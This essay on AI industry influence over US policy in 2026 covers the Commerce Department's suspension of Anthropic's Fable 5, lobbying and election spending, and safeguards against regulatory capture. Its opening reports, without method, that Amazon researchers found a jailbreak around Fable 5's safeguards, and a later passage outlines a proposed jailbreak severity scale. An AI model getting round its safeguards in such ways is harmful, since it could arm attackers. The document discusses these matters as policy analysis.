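The two sides disagree about what prompted this. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's version, in which the method could make a cyber weapon work and Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known.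 It argued that recalling models for flaws this small would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company said all eight other models it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. If so, the restriction did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and Commerce hasn't published its own evidence.

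### Whether Commerce had the authority

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a given export. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the new letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and considers its legal basis plausible but contested.

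The main question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company exports controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it releases the technology itself. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

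The Commerce Department could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which Anthropic itself has warned about. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts finished software.

Two other facts weaken the department's position. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access. The letter also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the restriction applied to foreigners from all countries.

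On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to Commerce asking for its evidence and legal basis. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Members of Congress who write AI legislation apparently couldn't find this out from the order. In July, Kessler told the House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and that the law didn't require such a review.

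Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted it a week later, so judges may never rule on whether it was lawful.

### What Anthropic gave and what it gained

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The last promise could affect products that didn't exist when Commerce intervened.

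Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the government's statement that it has no licensing scheme.

Anthropic also gained some influence over future decisions. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores four things:

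- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could find it.

A shared scale would give officials a clearer basis for acting than they had in June. By Anthropic's account, though, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, because other models could produce the same results. If the government adopts the scale, the company it restricted will have helped write the standard for restricting models. The scale may still be good, but officials should have people outside the industry test it on past cases.

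### OpenAI's delayed release

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Two White House offices had asked for this restriction, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. According to Axios, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

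The Information reported that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He publicly accepted extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. But the June order he had praised gives the government a part in choosing early users. OpenAI said the limited release was a short-term step and shouldn't become the norm.

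The full release came 13 days later. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes in the process (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted."

Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI may not have legally needed permission, but it had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a request to withdraw a model, so even a polite request would have been hard to turn down.

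The government seems to have treated the two labs unequally. Rozenshtein notes reports that it had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the action against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance and autonomous warfare. But OpenAI's model wasn't yet on the market, and the company did what officials asked. Without published criteria, nobody can tell whether the government was punishing a critic or responding to differences between the two cases.

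### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
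2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee is the most useful addition because, under most of the other plans, a damning audit goes to managers who want to release the model. A committee outside management could overrule them, though its members would still owe their duty to the company's shareholders.

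The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its auditor and what the auditor examines. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

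The accord added little for some signatories. Illinois had already passed a law requiring annual outside audits of the largest developers, and earlier in September Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators much closer access than the accord promises. The accord may matter more to the companies that hadn't made such promises.

### When each side has the upper hand

The labs have done best when negotiating general terms. The government needed their technical help and their signatures, and Trump had little interest in imposing terms by law if they refused. The September accord let them choose their own auditors and write their own standards.

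The government has done best when dealing with one lab over one finished model. During its standoff with the Commerce Department, Anthropic lost business every day its models were offline, while the department could wait. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the company could wait, so a legally doubtful order worked about as well as a sound one. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. Investors would be wary of a company whose main product the government might shut off.

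Labs and the government each have some leverage. Labs can largely write their own general commitments, and the government can coerce a lab without clear legal authority. But the government's power to coerce doesn't make up for the labs' freedom to set their own terms. Officials used that power over one jailbreak and one product launch, while there was still nobody to enforce promises about security, audits and internal models.

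The best argument for voluntary agreements is speed. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos alarmed officials in April, and Trump had signed an order by June. Congress was still considering frontier AI bills in September. If a model gave attackers a new weapon, a process that began with months of public comment would be too slow to help. Agreements also let evaluators see unreleased models, and officials can revise the tests without new legislation.

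Congress could let officials act within hours and still require them to state their reasons, apply the same criteria to every lab and defend the decision soon afterwards. Anthropic asked for something like this on the day it lost its models, writing that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could force the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. That threat will probably persuade most labs to take part. But it depends on a legal power that no court has confirmed, and a lab with enough money and patience could challenge that power.

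## What lobbying money and public comments achieve

AI companies and their executives pay lobbyists to talk to officials, fund campaigns to influence elections, and send written comments to agencies. Public records show roughly how much of this happens. It is much harder to tell whether it changes a law, because the outcome might have been the same without it.

### What companies report spending on lobbying

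Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. The latest figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The nine-month totals for Anthropic and OpenAI combine these with the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

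| Company | Earlier spending | January to September 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slightly over $1 million in its highest quarter of 2025 | $5.64 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $380,000 in 2023; no quarter above $1 million until 2026 | $3.75 million | $1.53 million |
| Nvidia | $640,000 in 2024; $6 million in 2025 | $6.04 million | $2.15 million |

Nvidia's lobbying figures are slightly inconsistent. Its nine-month total implies that it spent about $2.5 million in the first quarter, but UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that the company had never spent more than $2 million in a quarter before the summer. Nvidia also uses tax law's definition of lobbying, while the labs use the lobbying law's, so comparisons between them are rough.

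Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than newer AI companies do. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter. In the third quarter of 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million and Anthropic, which first registered to lobby that year, spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). But Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, tax and competition, and their totals don't show how much they spent on AI.

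Companies have to list the subjects they lobbied on, but not what they asked for. For the latest quarter, Anthropic listed export controls and a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI listed safety oversight, security tests of frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a listed subject doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular clause. When Anthropic took its draft bill to Congress in the autumn, the public could have learned from a filing that the company had discussed frontier AI legislation, but it learned from a leak that the draft would have kept agencies from halting a model without going to a judge.

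The labs' federal lobbying totals also exclude what they spend on lobbying state legislatures, which have passed most of the frontier AI laws, and what they give to advocacy groups. Anthropic has given $40 million to one such group, about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying over nine months.

The AI industry's clearest request to Congress was a ban on state AI rules. AI companies have so far failed to get one, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, which cites the Financial Times. Congress hasn't passed a law restricting the labs either, which suits companies that don't want to be regulated. Lobbying may have helped prevent such a law, but Congress also fails to pass bills that nobody lobbies against.

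### Two campaign networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. It can't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with their campaigns. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

Two networks of super PACs account for most of the election spending on AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and main donors, and *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) gives their total spending.

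| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without a strong federal standard |
| Main known money | $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | $1 million from Dario Amodei; $40 million from Anthropic to an affiliated nonprofit, not for elections |
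| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |

By April, Leading the Future had announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Its priorities include export controls on AI chips and more public information about AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

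Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit can't use its $40 million to influence the election of any candidate. The company didn't mention this restriction when it announced the first $20 million in February, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when a journalist asked. By then, the belief that a rich lab was funding election campaigns had probably made Public First look stronger to politicians and other donors.

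The restriction may not have limited Public First Action's election spending much. If Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money can go to campaigns. Nonprofits of this kind also can't make politics their main activity, which people usually take to mean that politics must account for less than half of their spending. Spending more on education therefore lets the group spend more of other donors' money on elections without breaking that rule.

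Smaller groups have joined in. The Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include AI workers and teachers' unions, opposes candidates the industry supports and wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran against another member of the State Assembly, Micah Lasher. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* breaks down the main outside spending.

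| Who spent | How much | On which side |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $8 million | Against Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | At least $10 million | For Lasher |
| Jobs and Democracy, part of Public First | Over $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| Dream NYC, backed by AI workers and others | $2.5 million | For Bores |

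Lasher won. With most of the votes counted, he had 39 percent and Bores had 35.

The race is a poor test of whether the bigger spender wins, because outside groups and donors spent roughly the same on each side once Bloomberg's money is included. People can cite the result as a victory for AI money, because Leading the Future got the result it paid for, or as evidence that AI money is useless, because the groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and lost.

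Bores also started well behind. Lasher had the support of the governor and of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, in a district where Democrats nearly always win. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31 percent on the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an April poll, but polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, and some put him ahead. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous, but his supporters' advertising or ordinary campaigning could also explain the improvement.

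The vote also wasn't a referendum on the RAISE Act, because the advertisements focused on other subjects. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells to government agencies. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post about the midterms, found that most advertisements from AI PACs didn't mention AI and dealt with subjects such as healthcare and the cost of living.

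Leading the Future also didn't gain an obvious ally. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centers, and he said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the big AI companies.

The campaign was probably meant mainly to frighten other politicians. Leading the Future seems to have copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and many people credited Fairshake with producing a Congress friendly to crypto. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in 2025 that the evidence that Fairshake had swung elections was weak and that its reputation owed more to marketing. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although crypto groups spent over $64 million on the race.

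A threat can influence politicians who believe it, even if it changes no election results. Researchers can't tell whether this one worked without knowing which bills legislators decided not to write. Most of the visible effects worked against Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the New York vote, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million.

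### The November results

NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 that Public First backed, with a few races still uncalled. These results reflect which races the groups entered more than the effect of their money. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would have won without the money. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

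Leading the Future lost all three of the close races it entered, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The same network funded both, so the difference probably owes more to the Democratic wave than to the network's money or its message on AI. The Guardrails Alliance and an allied group, Tomorrow Together, could claim that all 11 of their targets lost, but most of those targets were also Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave.

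Primaries are a better place to look for an effect, because the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little about them. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it expected to do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First spent over $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. The money could well have decided such a close race, but so could many other things.

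Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. When a politician and a donor do agree, the donor may have chosen someone who already held that view. Public First supported Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Both already favored regulating AI, so if the money had an effect, it was to help elect them to Congress.

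Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks that members of Congress will now be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. But the groups that want less regulation have an easier task, since it takes far fewer votes to stop a bill than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The network still has over $20 million and says that it will keep spending in 2028.

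### Whether comments change rules

Written comments leave a better record than private meetings, because agencies publish most of them and anyone can compare the requests with the final rule. Researchers who have made this comparison disagree about how much comments influence the rules.

Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee challenged this in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies appeared to move the final rules toward what businesses wanted, but not toward what other groups wanted. The effect was stronger when businesses sent a larger share of the comments.

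That is evidence of influence, though not necessarily of regulatory capture. The businesses may have had better information about what a rule would cost, and an agency that listened to them may have improved the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Companies with specialist staff can write such comments most easily.

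In more recent work, comments appear less influential. Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, also described by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially ones from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to protect their rules in court.

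The study by Tran and colleagues is about AI, but it measures the evidence commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. The team started with 13,698 comments, all on proposals or requests that had led to some government response. It removed attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and copies from mass campaigns. About a fifth of the comments remained. The statistical model accounted for each comment's length, the organization that wrote it and the proposal it addressed.

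Businesses cited relatively few sources, but their trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Companies may be leaving the formal arguments to their associations. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence industry supplies.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than others cited theirs, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organizations of various kinds accounted for over half of all self-citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64 percent were to preprints, papers that hadn't yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Officials should check such papers carefully. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, however.

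Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information it supplies in comments alone. That conclusion is reasonable, but it applies only to comments. A lab whose executives can meet the commerce secretary has less need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

### OpenAI and the AI Action Plan

Similar wording in a public comment and a policy can easily mislead, as the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows. In February the administration had asked the public what the plan should contain. One of the replies, submitted by OpenAI in March, complained about "overly burdensome" state laws. The finished plan said that federal AI funding shouldn't go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations.

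These two documents alone don't show that OpenAI supplied the idea. In its request for comments, the administration had already said that it wanted to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so OpenAI may have been repeating the government's language. The administration also received thousands of other submissions, and many companies and trade groups wanted fewer state rules.

OpenAI's more distinctive requests did less well. The plan left out the protection from state rules that the company wanted in exchange for sharing information, and said that Washington shouldn't interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws. OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted material, but the plan didn't address copyright.

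An unusual request would be better evidence of influence than a common word, especially if earlier government documents did not contain it and an official later explained why the government had adopted it. Google and Microsoft's identically worded request to the drafters of Europe's code of practice came closer to this standard.

### Staff who move between labs and government

People have moved between AI companies and government in both directions. Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, to lead the White House science office that helped write the Action Plan. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

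The public record of such moves is incomplete. Registered lobbyists must disclose certain government jobs they held in the previous 20 years. A former official who joins a lab to do other work, as Kelly did, doesn't appear in those filings, even if colleagues ask how officials at the old agency think.

Hiring from the labs is also one of the few ways the government can quickly get people who understand frontier models. Christiano's move gave a new testing body an experienced safety researcher, the kind of expertise critics say the government lacks. Hiring a former official also doesn't guarantee a company favorable treatment. In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which had housed Kelly's institute, restricted Anthropic's two best models.

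## Which safeguards reduce the risk of capture

Companies influence AI policy in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not work against another. For example, making officials wait before they can join a lab doesn't help the government learn what an unreleased model can do. Wei and colleagues therefore match their suggested remedies to particular channels of influence, though they call the list preliminary. Each remedy requires money, time or expertise, and each leaves at least one side of the debate unsatisfied.

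### Public staff who can test models

Officials who can test a model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. The United States, home to most of the leading labs, spends much less on such testing than Britain does.

CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a temporary loan that brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both ratios imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on its institute.

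| | Yearly funding | Staff | Powers over labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's | None; it relies on voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million to $90 million | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | No direct powers |
| EU AI Office | Part of a larger Commission department, so hard to compare | More than 125 in 2025, including many who don't supervise models | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines |

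IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the work the AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's current $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, and Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte told a hearing that the center really needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that a House rule kept the bill from going above $20 million.

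IFP also recommends creating a foundation through which companies and charities could support CAISI. This could bring in money quickly, but if CAISI relied on frontier labs for funding, it would have a new reason to please them. Congress could prevent this by barring donations from companies whose models CAISI tests.

More money wouldn't protect CAISI from political control. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would start answering to two White House advisers. Some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and funding, but critics told ABC News that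 the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

A tester that can't publish its findings is a weak check on the labs, because nobody outside government can compare those findings with the labs' own. Congress could require CAISI to publish each assessment by a deadline, withholding only details that would help an attacker.

Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that nobody published. Still, the British record suggests that a well-funded public tester can learn a lot without the power to give orders.

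A stronger public agency wouldn't satisfy Ball, who thinks groups other than the labs might also capture a central regulator. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and others, who could press the regulator to hold the technology back. This is a better argument against giving an agency wide power to block AI products than against letting it test them.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

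Tests of a finished model don't show what went wrong during training or which warnings managers ignored. Officials can learn about these from compulsory reports and from employees, if the law protects employees who speak up.

Khan identifies a weakness in the reports OpenAI proposes. The lab would write its own safety framework, report on its compliance and decide what to redact. The annual auditor would check whether the lab had followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan would have labs file an unredacted copy with a regulator and let someone else settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by having the outside evaluator say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate.

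Reporting rules also need to define clearly what must be reported. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Drafters of AI reporting rules could have the same trouble defining phrases such as "dangerous model behavior".

Whistleblower protection is easier to write because Congress can borrow from financial law and from California's SB 53. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report "severe risks", but it doesn't define the term, so employees would have to guess whether a court would consider a risk severe. Anthropic's proposal would protect anyone who reports in good faith, require anonymous reporting channels inside the company, and ban contracts that restrict people from reporting to the authorities.

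These rules have drawbacks. Labs would spend staff time on reports, some employees would present ordinary disagreements as safety failures, and managers might put fewer candid doubts in writing. The rules also wouldn't satisfy Chilukuri and others who want officials to work closely with the labs, since reports can't capture everything engineers know.

### Records of who asked for what

Lobbying reports don't show what a company asked for, so Anthropic's draft bill became public only through a leak. To find out whether a lab caused a change in a law, outsiders need to know whom it met, what wording it proposed and whom it paid.

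Since 1993, an executive order has required the White House office that reviews regulations to disclose its meetings with outsiders about rules under review, along with any documents they hand over. Congress has no such rule, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to it. Congress could require anyone paid to lobby on an AI bill to publish, within 30 days, any draft legislative text they give to a member's office. The rule would cover every lab, so companies whose drafts haven't leaked would lose their advantage over those whose drafts have.

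Birhane and colleagues want people who help make regulations to declare conflicts of interest, and want the same from conferences and journals that publish research on AI and society. Such a rule would have covered the undisclosed commercial ties behind the 2024 article that called for more evidence before regulation.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. One thought that publishing records of lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, while another considered the existing laws on lobbyists and foreign agents effective because officials enforce them strictly. The European experience supports the doubters. Campaigners used the Commission's records to show that companies dominated its meetings on AI, but publishing those records didn't bring anyone else into the meetings.

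The main benefit of keeping a record of proposed wording would be better evidence. Nobody outside the California legislature knows who asked for the removal of SB 53's evaluator requirement, and such a record might let researchers find out. However, officials might hear less frank advice, lobbyists could make their requests by phone instead, and small groups would have more paperwork. Hauser would still object because labs would still be writing the law, even if they published their drafts.

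### A funded third party

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explain why regulators and companies often benefit from cooperating. If a company trusts its regulator, it can report a problem early and get time to fix it instead of a fine. Both sides do better than if the company hid problems and the regulator punished every one it found.

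But cooperation depends on the same people dealing with each other repeatedly and having some discretion, and both conditions also make capture easier. Outsiders can't easily tell a regulator who is being patient with an honest company from one who is doing a friend a favor.

Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore bring in a public-interest group as a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would have three rights:

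- to see all the information the regulator sees;
- to take part in the negotiations;
- to take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator.

A company that wanted a lenient deal would then have to persuade the group as well as the regulator. Since a company might capture the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for that group's position.

Europe's code of practice gave civil society much less than this, and no special right to enforce the result. Advocacy groups may also have become involved too late. One European expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the most important stage might come before a proposal exists, because that is when officials decide how to frame the problem.

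Many nonprofits could not take on such a role without funding. California's utilities commission already pays consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions, and recovers the cost through utility bills. An AI regulator could pay for seats with a fee on the largest developers, as long as the developers had no say in which groups received the money.

Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation can slow down policy in a field that moves quickly. Secrecy also makes participation harder, because a regulator can't give every advocacy group a report on how a model helps someone make a pathogen. Experts from these groups would need security clearances, which take time and could exclude some good candidates. An uncompromising group could also block a deal that would serve the public.

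Free-market critics would probably like this safeguard least. The R Street Institute argues that sincere safety advocates already help established companies. If so, giving those advocates a seat and a right to sue would make matters worse. Adding seats for startups and open-source developers would partly answer the objection, since these groups would have reason to oppose rules that protect the leading labs.

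### Cooling-off periods and separation

Officials who hope to work for a lab may treat it gently while they are still in government. A cooling-off period makes them wait before taking the job. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, but it lets them advise new colleagues who do the lobbying. A stricter rule could bar anyone who had tested or regulated a lab from working there in any role for a year or two.

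People who move from a lab into government need different rules. They may own shares in their former employer or expect to go back, so they should sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the company. OpenAI's blueprint proposes temporary posts at CAISI for experienced researchers, but Khan points out that it doesn't mention these protections. She thinks some movement between the labs and CAISI is nearly unavoidable, because few people elsewhere know how to evaluate a frontier model.

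Wei and colleagues want tighter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and better enforcement of the existing limits. An academic they interviewed said government ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to spot a conflict of interest. Wei and colleagues also recognize that strict limits could leave government without the technical experts it needs.

Government pay makes this worse. IFP's estimate uses a salary of about $195,000, which is low by the labs' standards, and an engineer who also had to stay away from the labs for two years after leaving government might not take the job. The government could keep paying people while they wait. If ten people left CAISI each year, paying each of them a year's salary would cost about $2 million, or a fifth of CAISI's current appropriation.

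Birhane and colleagues draw stronger measures from other industries. They cite proposals from work on tobacco to separate public and private interests, with binding rules on how governments deal with companies. Under the international tobacco treaty's guidelines, governments should meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and should do so openly.

AI regulators would have trouble following this advice. A health ministry can study cigarettes without the manufacturer's help, but CAISI needs a lab's consent to test an unreleased model. A government could still assign the rules for a lab to people who don't work with its engineers on tests. Those rule-writers would lose some practical knowledge, and Leamer would say that this produces the ignorant policy he warned about.

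### Who picks and pays the auditor

Three remedies address the risk that labs will shop around for lenient auditors. Licensing lets the government exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors. Pooled funding, in which companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, stops a lab from withholding the fee after an unfavorable report. Random assignment keeps a lab from choosing its own auditor.

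The best test of these ideas comes from environmental regulation in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Some polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The regulator approved the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

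The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the usual system. For the rest:

1. The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent staff went back and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Factories' pollution also fell modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than who the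 auditors were.

The usual system had failed even though the regulator approved the auditors, so licensing alone wouldn't be enough for AI. But the researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. The repeated measurements may have been essential because they gave auditors reason to fear that someone would catch a false report. CAISI could do something similar by rerunning a sample of each evaluator's tests.

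Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model. Two honest auditors with good instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but experts haven't agreed on how to test for loss of control. Better incentives make evaluators more willing to report dangers but don't help them detect those dangers.

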